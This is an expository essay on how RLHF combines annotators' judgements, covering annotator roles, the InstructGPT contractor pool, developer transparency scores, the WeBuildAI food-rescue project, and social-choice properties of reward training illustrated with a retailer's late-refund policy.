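| Authority | A random, representative group | "What should the assistant be allowed to do?" | Avoid both of the checks above | As a real conflict that needs a fair rule |

### One set of answers to three questions

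Suppose ten support workers look at the late refund request. Six choose part credit, three choose refusal and one chooses a full refund.

If the company asked "Which best fits company policy?", the workers were trying to apply the managers' rule. The managers meant the deadline as written, so seven of the ten made a mistake. The managers can correct those answers before training the model on them, or train the workers and ask again. They might also conclude that they wrote the policy badly, since most of the people who apply it misread it, but the result doesn't oblige them to offer credit.

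If the company asked ten workers "What would most colleagues accept?", the six who chose part credit were predicting what their colleagues would accept. Managers can't refute that prediction by citing the policy, but they should test it by asking the colleagues, because six predictions out of ten don't mean that 60% of staff would accept credit. Nearly everyone might accept it, if the other four workers misjudged their colleagues. To learn the proportion, the company would have to ask a representative sample of staff what each person would accept. Even if managers believed the result, they could still tell the assistant to refuse, because what staff would accept is only one consideration in setting a refund policy.

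If the company asked "What should the assistant be allowed to do?", and had agreed to be bound by the answer, the six have made a decision. A manager who finds it too generous can argue against it next time but can't mark the six as wrong. The difficulty is in choosing the ten. A random draw from the support team represents the support team, and the decision also affects customers, who want the money, and owners, who pay it. (Whether even a perfectly representative panel would have a right to decide is a separate question.)

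In all three cases, the preference data would record that six people chose credit, and a reward model would learn the same thing from it. A company that doesn't store the question with the answers can't later tell whether it trained the model on its staff's reading of the rules, their guesses about each other or their decision.

### Mixed roles

Coyne thinks evidence and authority can go together, since people accept a jury's verdict partly because jurors are likely to get it right and partly because the court picked them at random. Extension is incompatible with authority, because managers who select annotators for agreeing with them, coach them with worked examples and overrule them when they stray remove the independence that authority requires. Extension usually conflicts with evidence too, because the two have different targets, except when the designers themselves want to follow the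 evidence. If the retailer's policy were "do whatever most customers would consider fair", the right annotators would be people who know what customers consider fair, even if they think quite differently from the managers.

Coyne describes three ways in which muddled roles spoil the training. The first, "self-defeat", happens when parts of the process work against each other, as when a retailer asks staff what the assistant should be allowed to do and then drops those who often disagree with management. The second, "fragmentation", comes from vague instructions. If workers are asked only for "the better reply", one might judge by the policy, another by what colleagues think and another by their own preference. The split of six, three and one could then come from ten people answering three different questions. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why annotators so often disagree. The explanation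 is plausible, and a company could test it cheaply by giving matched groups of staff differently worded instructions.

Coyne considers "misattribution" especially serious. It means giving the public a false account of whose judgement the model follows. The retailer might tell customers that front-line staff decided how the assistant treats late returns, when managers had corrected the staff's answers. The staff would then appear responsible for a harsh refusal they didn't choose.

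Coyne's main advice is to split annotation into dimensions, each with the role that suits it, instead of asking for one overall judgement. The choice of role depends mainly on what would make an answer correct. In the refund case, whether the customer missed the deadline is a factual matter, so the company should ask someone who can read the order record. Whether the refusal sounds insulting depends on how customers hear it, so the company should ask customers. The tone is largely the company's own business, since the assistant and the reputation are its own, and annotators can extend the managers' taste. How lenient to be has no independent right answer, and Coyne's framework allows either extension or authority there. Extension keeps responsibility clearly with the company, while authority gives a say to people who have to live with the result.

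Rating each dimension separately takes more annotation and more computing, though Coyne cites experiments in which separate ratings worked better than a single overall rating. It also leaves open how much each dimension should count when, for example, a reply is accurate but insulting. Coyne answers that any single score already contains hidden weights, and that a company can also ask whether the weights should come from extension, evidence or authority. This is correct, but somebody still has to decide who sets the weights, and unless the company arranges otherwise, that will be its managers.

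The same analysis covers the projects in which a language model replaced the annotators. Coyne discusses constitutional AI, a method in which people write principles and a model judges which responses follow them. The model's judgements extend the views of whoever wrote the principles. When the model decides what counts as "harmful" or "fair", it relies on how people used those words in its training text. That usage is some evidence about the people who wrote that text, but not about the retailer's staff or customers. In a variant called collective constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to be representative writes the principles, so the model extends that group's judgement instead of the developer's.

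### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

The 2022 InstructGPT paper is unusually explicit about whose preferences shaped the model, in a section headed "Who are we aligning to?" Ouyang and colleagues named the contractors who compared the model's outputs, themselves as the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and the customers whose requests supplied most of the training material. They said they were not aligning the model to any broader notion of "human values", and they did not claim that these were the right people to ask.

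The researchers chose the contractors partly for agreeing with them. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared the results with their own, using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate requests, which the researchers graded. Coyne reads this as a clear case of extension. The researchers also asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they could identify sensitive speech, and used the answers to assemble a team with broad coverage. This fits Coyne's reading less well than selecting for agreement does, because it treats the contractors as a source of knowledge that the researchers lacked.

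Nineteen of the roughly 40 contractors answered a voluntary demographic survey. Three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the contractors did not represent everyone who would use or be affected by the models.

The meaning of the contractors' agreement rate of about 73% depends on their role. If their job was to extend the researchers' judgement, the other 27% was mostly error, but if they were reporting their own values, some of it was real disagreement that the single score hid. Most comparisons had only one contractor, so the data could not separate error from disagreement. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Extending the researchers' judgement assumes that they share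 one, and these researchers seem to have differed among themselves about as much as their contractors did. A retailer would benefit from checking whether its managers agree about late refunds before asking anyone to imitate them.

OpenAI also recruited a second group of labellers, who were not screened and produced no training data. They agreed with one another 77% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. Their similar preferences suggest that the model had not just picked up the quirks of the 40 people in the first group. But the second group came from the same hiring platforms, so the result is weak evidence about people outside that workforce.

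The researchers decided how the contractors should rank values, and they changed that ranking within one project. They told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The contractors also judged requests without seeing where the answer would appear, so they had to guess what the customer wanted.

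The customers were a selected group too. For most of the project, people got access to OpenAI's models from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees, which biased the group towards the employees' networks. OpenAI took no more than 200 requests from any one customer, so that heavy users would not dominate. A company collecting feedback from its own staff needs a similar limit, because each comparison has equal weight in training, and a worker who rates 500 replies therefore has ten times the influence of one who rates 50.

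### What developers disclose now

A company that fine-tunes a supplier's model inherits the judgements of the supplier's annotators, and may have trouble finding out who they were. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on their public disclosure of 100 items. These include the main sources of newly made human data, the developer's instructions, and how the workers are paid, where they live and what protections they have. The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the least disclosed topics.

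The fall is partly due to a harder test. The team changed the items and made the criteria for several of them stricter, according to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously published. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models in question, which include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Newer models have since replaced both.

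Buyers have some choice over how transparent their developer is. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. But even full marks on the items about human data would not show what standing the annotators had, because a developer can publish its instructions and pay rates without saying whether its annotators resembled the model's users or how often its researchers overruled them.

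### How the pool becomes skewed

Leaving people out of a company's pool of annotators can be enough to make the pool's judgements unreliable. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that knowledge is spread across a group and that people in different positions notice different things. Their example is an organisation reviewing its strengths and weaknesses, which will get a more reliable picture from staff at several levels than from top management alone. They add that people on the margins of a group can often see problems that its central members miss. They support these claims with argument and examples from the history of science, not with an experiment on language models.

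The argument favours a diverse pool, which Coyne distinguishes from a representative one. A diverse pool covers a wide range of people, while a representative pool roughly matches their proportions in the population. The retailer needs diversity to discover how a refund rule might do harm. One customer who missed the deadline because she was in hospital can reveal a problem with the rule, however rare her situation is. But a pool full of unusual cases would mislead the retailer about what customers in general consider fair, so for that question it needs a representative pool. Under pure extension, neither diversity nor representativeness matters much, because the best annotators are those who think like the managers.

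Staff may also answer differently when their employer can see what they say. Ouyang and colleagues described a similar problem with their contractors, whose preferences they said were influenced by the instructions, by being paid, and by who gave the instructions. An employee has more to lose than a contractor with other clients. The support worker whose full refunds count against her in her monthly review has a good reason to choose refusal if her name is on the answer, even when asked what the assistant should be allowed to do. The company would then mistake a repetition of its own policy for her opinion.

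This pressure does no harm when the company only wants its policy applied, but it undermines evidence about what staff accept and any decision that staff are supposed to make. Anonymous answers would help, though how much is uncertain. The company could still record whether each came from a manager or a support worker, provided the groups are large enough that this doesn't identify anyone. Both Coyne and the InstructGPT researchers call for more study of how instructions and other design choices change annotators' answers.

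Outside contractors have less reason to fear the company's managers, and they can apply a written policy if someone explains it well. But they aren't members of the organisation, so they are poorly placed to say what most of its staff would accept, and they have no standing to decide for staff or customers. Bridgewater's trouble with outside annotators shows that contractors can struggle even with extension when the standard is an expert's unwritten judgement.

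### A charity whose stakeholders built the rule

The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue passes on food that shops and canteens can no longer use. When a donor calls, a dispatcher chooses a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. Around 2018, a dispatcher might handle more than 100 donations on a busy day. A fifth of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations, partly because dispatchers tended to pick places they had used recently. Sending food to needier places could mean longer drives for volunteers, so the people involved had different interests in where it went.

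*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year-long project in which those stakeholders designed an algorithm to recommend recipients. Each participant built a small scoring model, and the algorithm combined the models' outputs by vote. The project did not fine-tune a language model, but it is still useful here because it dealt openly with questions that most fine-tuning projects leave to the engineers, including who takes part and how much each group counts.

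The 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one, were all three staff who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six people from donor organisations. Each began by answering 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in travel time, local poverty, time since the last donation and a few other factors. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each participant gave each factor. A recipient's score was the weighted sum of its factors, so each participant had something like a personal reward model.

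Participants could then write a second model by hand, giving points to each factor, and compare it with the one learned from their answers. Of the fifteen who did so, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own. One recipient's representative kept his handwritten rules, even though they predicted his answers less well than the learned model did (76% against 90%), because he thought policy should come from principles and not from case-by-case choices. A member of the charity's staff found that comparing cases made her think about travel time and daily operations, while writing rules made her favour poorer areas. She chose the learned model because she found it more realistic. The method of asking therefore changed what the same person appeared to value, and a company that collects only pairwise comparisons will miss what people would express by writing rules.

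The researchers tested each model against new answers from the person it represented, not against the charity's view of the right answer. This suits the authority role, since it checks whether the model reflects that person's judgement, regardless of whether anyone else agrees. However, eight people, including four of the six donors, left before models were compared and chosen, and the final algorithm included their models anyway.

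All but one of the participants who discussed the matter thought some groups should have more influence than others. Averaging their suggestions gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Thirteen of 15 gave staff the most, because staff ran the operation and knew the whole system. Fourteen of 15, including the donors themselves, put donors last or joint last. Donors have no further part once the food leaves the building. Each group's votes were split evenly among its members, so each of the three staff members' models had about 15 votes in every 100, compared with three for each recipient's model and fewer than two for each donor's.

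For each donation, every model ranked the eligible recipients, and the Borda rule gave a recipient more points the higher each model ranked it. Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. The less-favoured half of recipient organisations received about 20% of donations under the algorithm, compared with about 5% under the dispatchers. The median poverty rate in the areas served was 21.6% instead of 18.3%. The median trip was slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15, so the feared conflict between fairness and distance did not appear in this data.

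These are good results, but they are weaker evidence about participation than they seem. The only other comparison was with picking recipients at random, which spread donations even more evenly. The study didn't test an algorithm designed by the three staff alone, which might also have beaten busy dispatchers working from memory. It also relied on past records, and the charity had not yet used the system.

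The evidence on how participants reacted is more direct, though it comes from interviews with a small, self-selected group. All of them said that including several groups made the algorithm or the charity seem fairer. Staff learned that they disagreed with one another over whether to favour mid-sized or larger organisations, and that volunteers cared less about travel time than staff had assumed. One staff member said they tended to hear from the people who complained. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, which mattered most to her, though she still considered the algorithm fair.

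The people who eat the food had no model of their own. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually don't know where the food comes from, and that the charity had no contact details for them for privacy reasons. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. This was a practical choice, but these staff could misjudge their clients, just as the study found that the charity's staff had misjudged volunteers they dealt with regularly. Recruiting through an email from the charity narrowed the group further, and all but one of the participants were white. The researchers planned to include clients and recruit more widely in the next version.

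It is also unclear how much authority the participants had. They gave staff the most votes largely because of what staff knew, which is a reason to treat staff as a source of evidence. The algorithm showed a dispatcher its top 12 recipients and how each stakeholder group ranked them, and the dispatcher made the final choice. Most participants welcomed this, since a dispatcher may have information the model lacks. One staff member said she might use the groups' rankings to break a tie between similar organisations, which would make the stakeholders' votes advice.

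The retailer could copy much of this for the refund decision. Managers, support staff and customers could each build a model from a few factors, such as the number of days late, the price and the reason given, and the combined result could determine what the assistant offers. Doing the same for the wording of the reply would be harder. Lee and colleagues used fewer than ten factors, all of which participants could understand, and expected that methods like theirs would need new techniques to handle hundreds. Nobody can list in advance everything that makes one written answer better than another, which is why companies train reward models on whole responses.

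## How training merges conflicting judgements into one score

Anyone at 412 Food Rescue could look up the voting rule that combined the participants' models. A reward model also combines people's judgements by a voting rule, but the rule is implicit in the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. Engineers usually choose a loss function because it is easy to optimise. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that machine-learning systems therefore often apply voting rules that nobody has examined as voting rules.

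### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response y a score r(y), and assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring y to another response z depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

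Training looks for the scores that make the recorded judgements as likely as possible. Each comparison adds this amount to the loss:

log(1 + exp(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))))

A comparison adds 0.13 to the training loss if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. When 51 people choose A over B and 49 choose B over A, the loss for that pair alone is lowest if A scores 0.04 points higher than B.

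These compromises can conflict when there are three responses. Suppose the retailer asks 100 employees to compare three responses to the late refund request: refusal (A), partial credit (B) and a full refund (C). The 51 in finance rank A first, B second and C third. The 49 in customer support rank B first, C second and A third. A therefore beats both B and C by 51 to 49, while B beats C by 100 to 0.

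No three scores can reproduce these results. If A scores very slightly above both B and C, then B and C must have almost equal scores, but all 100 employees put B well ahead of C. The loss is smallest when B scores 0.71 points above A and C scores 0.80 points below A, which ranks part credit (B) first. These scores imply that 67% of employees would choose part credit over refusal (A), but only 49% did.

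### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

The Borda score of a response is how often people prefer it to another response drawn at random from the candidates. People prefer part credit to refusal in 49% of comparisons and to a full refund in 100%, so its Borda score is 0.745. Refusal scores 0.51 and the full refund 0.245. The reward model put the three responses in the same order, and Halpern and colleagues set out the theorem that explains why. If the training data show what share of people prefer each response in every pair, and the model can give each response any score, then the scores that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss rank the responses exactly by Borda score.

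The proof starts at the point where the loss is smallest, so a tiny change to one response's reward can't reduce it further. The effect of such a change depends on the difference between how often the model predicts that the response will beat a randomly drawn candidate and how often it really does. At the minimum, these two rates must be equal. Part credit, for example, has a predicted win rate of 67% against refusal and 82% against a full refund. Both predictions are wrong, but their average, 74.5%, matches part credit's Borda score. A response's predicted win rate rises with its reward, and all the responses face the same set of candidates, so a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward.

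The equation central to this proof goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell connected the result to RLHF. According to *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, DPO follows the same rule if the pairs come from the model's own starting distribution. The chapter describes two cases where this fails in practice: when a company oversamples some kinds of response, such as long or controversial ones, and when different sorts of people judge different pairs.

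Borda favours responses that most people find acceptable over those that a narrow majority likes best. Part credit is nobody's last choice, while 49 people put refusal last. Critics object that the rule can favour bland answers. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, then red, then green, and two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red wins by 7 points to 6, even though most rank blue first. The paper calls this counterintuitive, but it is a fault only if the aim is to follow the majority. A company that wanted to minimise the number of angry customers might well prefer red, which nobody ranks last.

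The influence of unpopular options is harder to defend. If the retailer had left the full refund off the list, refusal would have won by 51 to 49. Every employee prefers part credit to a full refund, but including the full refund makes part credit the winner, because part credit gets most of its points from being ranked above it.

### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Many developers ask several people about each pair of responses and keep only the majority's answer. This changes the voting rule, though developers may intend only to remove noise. A 51–49 result then counts the same as a 100–0 result, so a response's average win rate becomes the share of its comparisons in which the majority prefers it. Ranking responses by the number of majority comparisons they win is called the Copeland rule. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that training on majority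 labels produces exactly this ranking.

In the refund case, refusal beats both part credit and a full refund in head-to-head comparisons, and part credit beats a full refund. The same opinions from the same 100 employees can therefore produce an assistant that offers part credit or one that refuses, depending on one step in preparing the data.

Now suppose the retailer adds 120 customers, who all rank C over B over A. The full refund then beats refusal by 169 to 51 and part credit by 120 to 100, and it wins under both rules.

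| Response | Borda score, 100 employees | Contests won, 100 employees | Borda score, with 120 customers | Contests won, with 120 customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuse | 0.510 | 2 | 0.232 | 0 |
| B: part credit | 0.745 | 1 | 0.611 | 1 |
| C: full refund | 0.245 | 0 | 0.657 | 2 |

Using a different rule did not change the winner here, but asking different people moved the full refund from last place to first.

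If one response beats every other by majority (a Condorcet winner), Copeland always picks it, but Borda may not. Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF often has Copeland's advantage anyway, because developers usually pay only one annotator to judge each pair. Every result is then 1–0, so Borda and Copeland agree, which might explain why RLHF works well despite Borda's theoretical faults.

This argument holds for the labels but shows less about the people who gave them. If the retailer picked an employee at random for each of the three pairs, the "majority" that training follows on each pair would be one person's answer. Refusal would come top about 26% of the time and part credit 49%, with a three-way tie otherwise. A reward model also learns from many similar requests. If different employees judged a thousand late refunds, their individual answers would largely average out, and the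 51–49 split would reappear in the data. I expect the scores would then move back towards Borda.

### How training magnifies small gaps

RLHF next turns the scores into behaviour. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues describe, the probability that the trained model gives a response is proportional to

(the starting model's probability) × exp(s × score)

where s is how strongly training pursues high scores. With the 120 customers included, the fitted scores put the full refund only 0.13 points above part credit. Suppose the starting model gives all three replies equally often. When s is 1, the trained assistant offers a full refund 46% of the time and part credit 41%. When s is 10, the figures are 79% and 21%. When s is 30, the assistant gives a full refund 98% of the time, though 100 of the 220 people preferred part credit.

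Weak training, by contrast, preserves the supplier's habits. If the starting model refused 90% of late requests and gave full refunds in only 1%, the assistant trained with s at 1 would still refuse about 74%. The annotators would have had little effect on what customers experience, even though they gave refusal the lowest score by a wide margin.

### Near-duplicate responses

A language model asked for candidate replies may produce the same refusal in dozens of wordings. Borda counts each wording as a separate candidate, which can change the result. In the example of the 100 employees, part credit loses narrowly to each version of the refusal and leads only because it easily beats the full refund. That win counts for less as more refusals are added. If the employees split evenly between any two wordings of the refusal, then once 49 paraphrases of it are among the candidates, each scores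 0.5004 and part credit scores 0.5002. Refusal therefore overtakes part credit, although no employee's preferences have changed.

The number of paraphrases depends on the model that wrote the candidates. If a supplier's model tends to refuse, as most of the models in the study of torn shirts did, refusals will fill much of the list before any annotator sees it. Someone who wanted refusal to win could also add more refusals deliberately.

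In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that standard reward training has this weakness and propose a remedy. They represent each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the share of that space that is nearer to it than to any other candidate, and each comparison counts in proportion to the weights of both responses. Near-duplicates therefore share roughly the weight that one of them would have alone. If part credit, the full refund and the 49 refusals combined each had the same weight, part credit would win again.

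Procaccia and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, which wrote descriptions of Paris and also played annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training gave romance the highest average score, but art scored highest after the researchers added near-duplicate descriptions. With the weights, adding them barely changed the scores. The test used one prompt and simulated annotators, and the researchers say it doesn't show how common the problem is.

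The remedy also depends on a good measure of similarity. "We can refund this order" and "We can't refund this order" differ by only a few characters, and a measure that placed them close together would make two opposite decisions share a weight. A company could avoid some of these errors by sorting candidates by decision first, then by wording.

### Reward models that cannot fit every judgement

The Borda theorem assumes that each response's score can vary independently of the others. A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every response from features of its text, so correcting one score changes others.

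*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest such model, which multiplies each feature by a number and adds up the results. It proves that, for a broad family of loss functions that includes Bradley–Terry's, the trained model can score one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other. Ordinary Borda never overrides a unanimous preference, so this failure comes from restricting the model to this form. The model can also depart from the majority's ranking, even when the majority preferences are consistent with one another.

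Training can misrank two replies even when everyone agrees which is better, because it minimises the total loss over all comparisons. Everyone at the retailer might prefer a refusal that mentions the deadline to one that doesn't. If the two replies differ by only a few words, ranking them wrongly adds little to the loss, and training may leave that error in place if doing so improves the fit on comparisons between very different replies.

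*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the result to more flexible reward models, according to Halpern and colleagues. These proofs show that such cases exist, but not how often they arise in practice. A company can easily check its own model by counting how many the reward model gets wrong of the pairs on which all its annotators agreed.

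### The welfare that comparisons miss

A comparison records which response someone prefers, but very little about how much the choice matters to them. People who barely care answer inconsistently, so the consistency of their answers gives some indication of how strong a preference is. But once a preference is strong enough, people give the same answer nearly every time, which makes someone with a great deal at stake hard to distinguish from someone with a moderate amount.

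Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much merging conflicting judgements into one score can reduce average welfare. They rate each person's welfare from a response between 0 and 1, and assume that someone who gains d more from one response than from another will choose it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)). The larger β is, the more reliably choices follow welfare. They define distortion as the best achievable average welfare divided by the average that a training method achieves, so a distortion of 2 means that half the achievable welfare is lost.

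Suppose β is 5 and the only options are refusal and a full refund. Of 100 people, 20 gain 1 from a full refund and nothing from refusal. The other 80 gain 0.1 from refusal and nothing from a full refund. On average, the comparisons will split almost 50–50, because the 20 choose the refund nearly every time and the 80 lean only slightly towards refusal. The full refund produces an average welfare of 0.20 and refusal only 0.08, but a method that uses only the pooled comparisons cannot detect this difference.

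Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes just one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, even with unlimited data. When β is 5, this limit is roughly 2.5, the ratio in the refund example. For RLHF without a limit on how far the model may drift, the worst-case distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most about β²/4. With a drift limit, it can grow exponentially with β, or have no upper bound if the company samples pairs in certain skewed ways.

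The exponential case needs an unusual mismatch between the comparisons and the model's own responses. For example, nearly all the comparisons might involve a full refund, while the model being trained almost never writes one and the drift limit keeps it from starting to. Whether training favours refusal or part credit then depends mostly on how well each did against the full refund, and little on the few direct comparisons between the two.

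*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares one of the original researchers, reaches a more favourable conclusion. It studies a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores. When the responses in the training data resemble those the model gives before RLHF, the result can be nearly as good on average as the best possible model. A mismatch reduces welfare, but only moderately unless it is extreme. A company would therefore do better to have people compare replies its own model wrote than to reuse comparisons of another model's replies.

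Training that produces good results on average can still serve some people badly. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses, and calculated how each would fare under different training methods. Both RLHF on the pooled data and directly maximising average welfare would leave some of them worse off than they would be with a model that chose between responses at random.

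Better data would help. With only one comparison from each person, a company can't tell an indifferent group from a bitterly divided one, since both produce a 50–50 split. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the range of preferences in the group, provided the company records which answers came from the same person. The time people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

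### What Nash learning guarantees

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the single score with a model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. It treats training as a game between two versions of the assistant, in which a version wins by producing the preferred response. Training aims for an equilibrium, a way of responding that no rival would beat on average. If training reaches it without a drift limit, a randomly chosen annotator will prefer the assistant's response to any rival's at least half the time.

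If one response beats every other by majority, Nash learning trains the assistant to always give that response. With only the 100 employees in the pool, the assistant would refuse every late request. Once the 120 customers joined, it would pay every one in full. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that when there is no such winner, the majorities must form a cycle. For example, some customers might find credit insulting and rank a full refund (C) over a plain refusal (A) over credit (B). If these customers, finance and support each made up a third of the pool, A would beat B, B would beat C and C would beat A, each by two to one. Borda and Copeland would both produce a three-way tie, and Nash learning would have the assistant give each reply a third of the time.

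That mixture reflects the disagreement, but a retailer might struggle to defend giving two customers with identical late returns different answers by chance. Random variation does less harm when the assistant is only choosing how to word a reply.

The guarantee on welfare is stronger. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's worst-case distortion is about β/2, which is the best that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. This holds however the company samples the pairs. If training limits how far the model can drift, distortion is measured against the best model within that limit. Exact copies of a response make no difference either, though Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies still can. These guarantees don't protect a minority, since a group of 49 that loses every contest by two votes gets nothing. Keeping that group's view in the model takes other methods,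 such as separate rewards for each group.

### What Arrow's theorem implies

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet four reasonable conditions at once. The rule must produce a complete group ranking from any set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must place it higher. No single person's ranking may always determine the group's. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

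This result applies to any reward model that ranks three or more replies from people's rankings. Borda violates independence, which is why removing the full refund from the list changed the order of refusal and part credit. Copeland can violate the same condition in other cases. More annotators or cleaner data won't help, because the theorem already assumes that the rule has everyone's complete ranking. The retailer should therefore expect its choice of candidate replies to affect the outcome, and should have someone review that choice.

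Arrow's theorem shows that, with three or more options, no rule can meet all its conditions for every possible set of rankings. With only two options, majority rule meets them all. A rule can still behave well on the rankings a company actually has, so the theorem doesn't prove that combining preferences is hopeless, as people sometimes claim. It also doesn't make all rules equally bad. According to Stanford, Borda meets a weaker form of independence, which lets the ranking of two options depend also on how many other options each person ranks between them. The theorem uses rankings alone, so it doesn't apply in the same form to a method that can measure how much people gain or lose.

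The refund case produces no cycle with only its original groups. Its options run from strict to generous, and each of these groups has a favourite point on that line and likes options less the further they are from it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. When everyone's preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority votes between pairs of options never form a cycle. The customers who find credit insulting don't have single-peaked preferences, and adding them created the cycle.

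Training also differs from an election, and *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) examines how such differences affect what the classical theorems mean for RLHF. An election picks a winner from a fixed list of candidates. A reward model learns from a small sample of possible replies and has to score new ones, and the result that matters is how often the assistant gives each reply. Arrow's theorem concerns only the step that combines the rankings, so a company could satisfy most of its conditions at that step and still end up with a badly behaved assistant.

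### When a department exaggerates

Everything so far assumes that annotators answer honestly. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite each proved that this can't be guaranteed in general. Their result applies to any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings, when people may hold any ranking, at least three options can win and no one person always decides. Under any such rule, there is some situation in which someone does better by lying.

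Finance could exploit this at the retailer. It wants refusal, but Borda selects part credit. Suppose its 51 employees pretend to dislike part credit most, ranking refusal first, the full refund second and part credit last. Refusal keeps its score of 0.51, the full refund rises to 0.50 and part credit falls to 0.49, so refusal wins.

The plan is risky because, if customer support guesses what finance is doing, its 49 employees can rank C over B over A. The full refund, finance's least favourite result, then wins with 0.745. Finance also needs at least 48 of its 51 employees to lie. The theorem proves that an opportunity to gain by lying exists somewhere, but not how often one comes up or whether people would notice it. A department with a budget to protect has more reason to try than contractors paid by the hour, who have little.

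Exaggeration is easier when the company asks for ratings. Suppose finance honestly rates refusal 7 out of 10 and part credit 5, while support rates them 3 and 7. Part credit has the higher average, at 5.98 against 5.04. If finance changes its ratings to 10 and 1, refusal has the higher average, at 6.57 against 3.94. Finance can do this without planning or knowing what support will do. Asking only which response is better prevents this, but also loses honest information about how much people care.

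Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by lying in ordinary pooled RLHF if annotators answer consistently, the training questions match those the model will face, and a simple formula describes everyone's preferences. In their analysis, the model chooses between two given responses, with probabilities that follow from the scores. In that setting, lying about part credit and the full refund would only hurt finance when the assistant had to choose between those two. But the finance example shows that lying can help when an assistant is trained hard towards the single highest score.

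They also discuss picking one person at random for each request and answering as that person would, a rule that nobody can manipulate. In the worst case, a small group that cares intensely can lose almost everything to a majority that barely minds, but the loss of welfare was limited in four sets of real choices, including those from 412 Food Rescue.

For the refund policy alone, the retailer could more simply ask each person for their favourite point between strict and generous, and take the median. The median is refusal if only the 100 employees are asked, and a full refund if customers are included. When preferences are single-peaked, nobody gains by exaggerating, since someone who already favours a stricter policy than the median can't move it by claiming to want an even stricter one. The retailer could then write the result into a prompt or use it to label the training data.

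## Giving stakeholder groups explicit weights

When 120 customers joined the retailer's 100 employees, the full refund went from last place to first, though nobody had decided that customers should count for more than half. A company could instead fix each group's share, so that customers count for, say, 30% however many of them answer. Foster and Rawski (2025) took a similar approach in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*. They used a formula instead of annotators to decide which responses a model should learn to prefer. The formula weighs the welfare of shareholders, employees, consumers and society.

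### The utility function

A utility function gives every outcome a score, and the outcome with the highest score counts as best. Foster and Rawski took theirs from economics, where it is called a constant elasticity of substitution function:

U = (θ₁W₁^ρ + θ₂W₂^ρ + θ₃W₃^ρ + θ₄W₄^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Each W is the welfare that a decision gives to one group. For shareholders it is profit, and for employees it is pay above the lowest wage they would accept. For consumers it is the difference between the most they would pay and what they do pay, and for society it is the value of side benefits such as environmental projects. Each θ (theta) is a stakeholder weight, and the four weights add up to 1.

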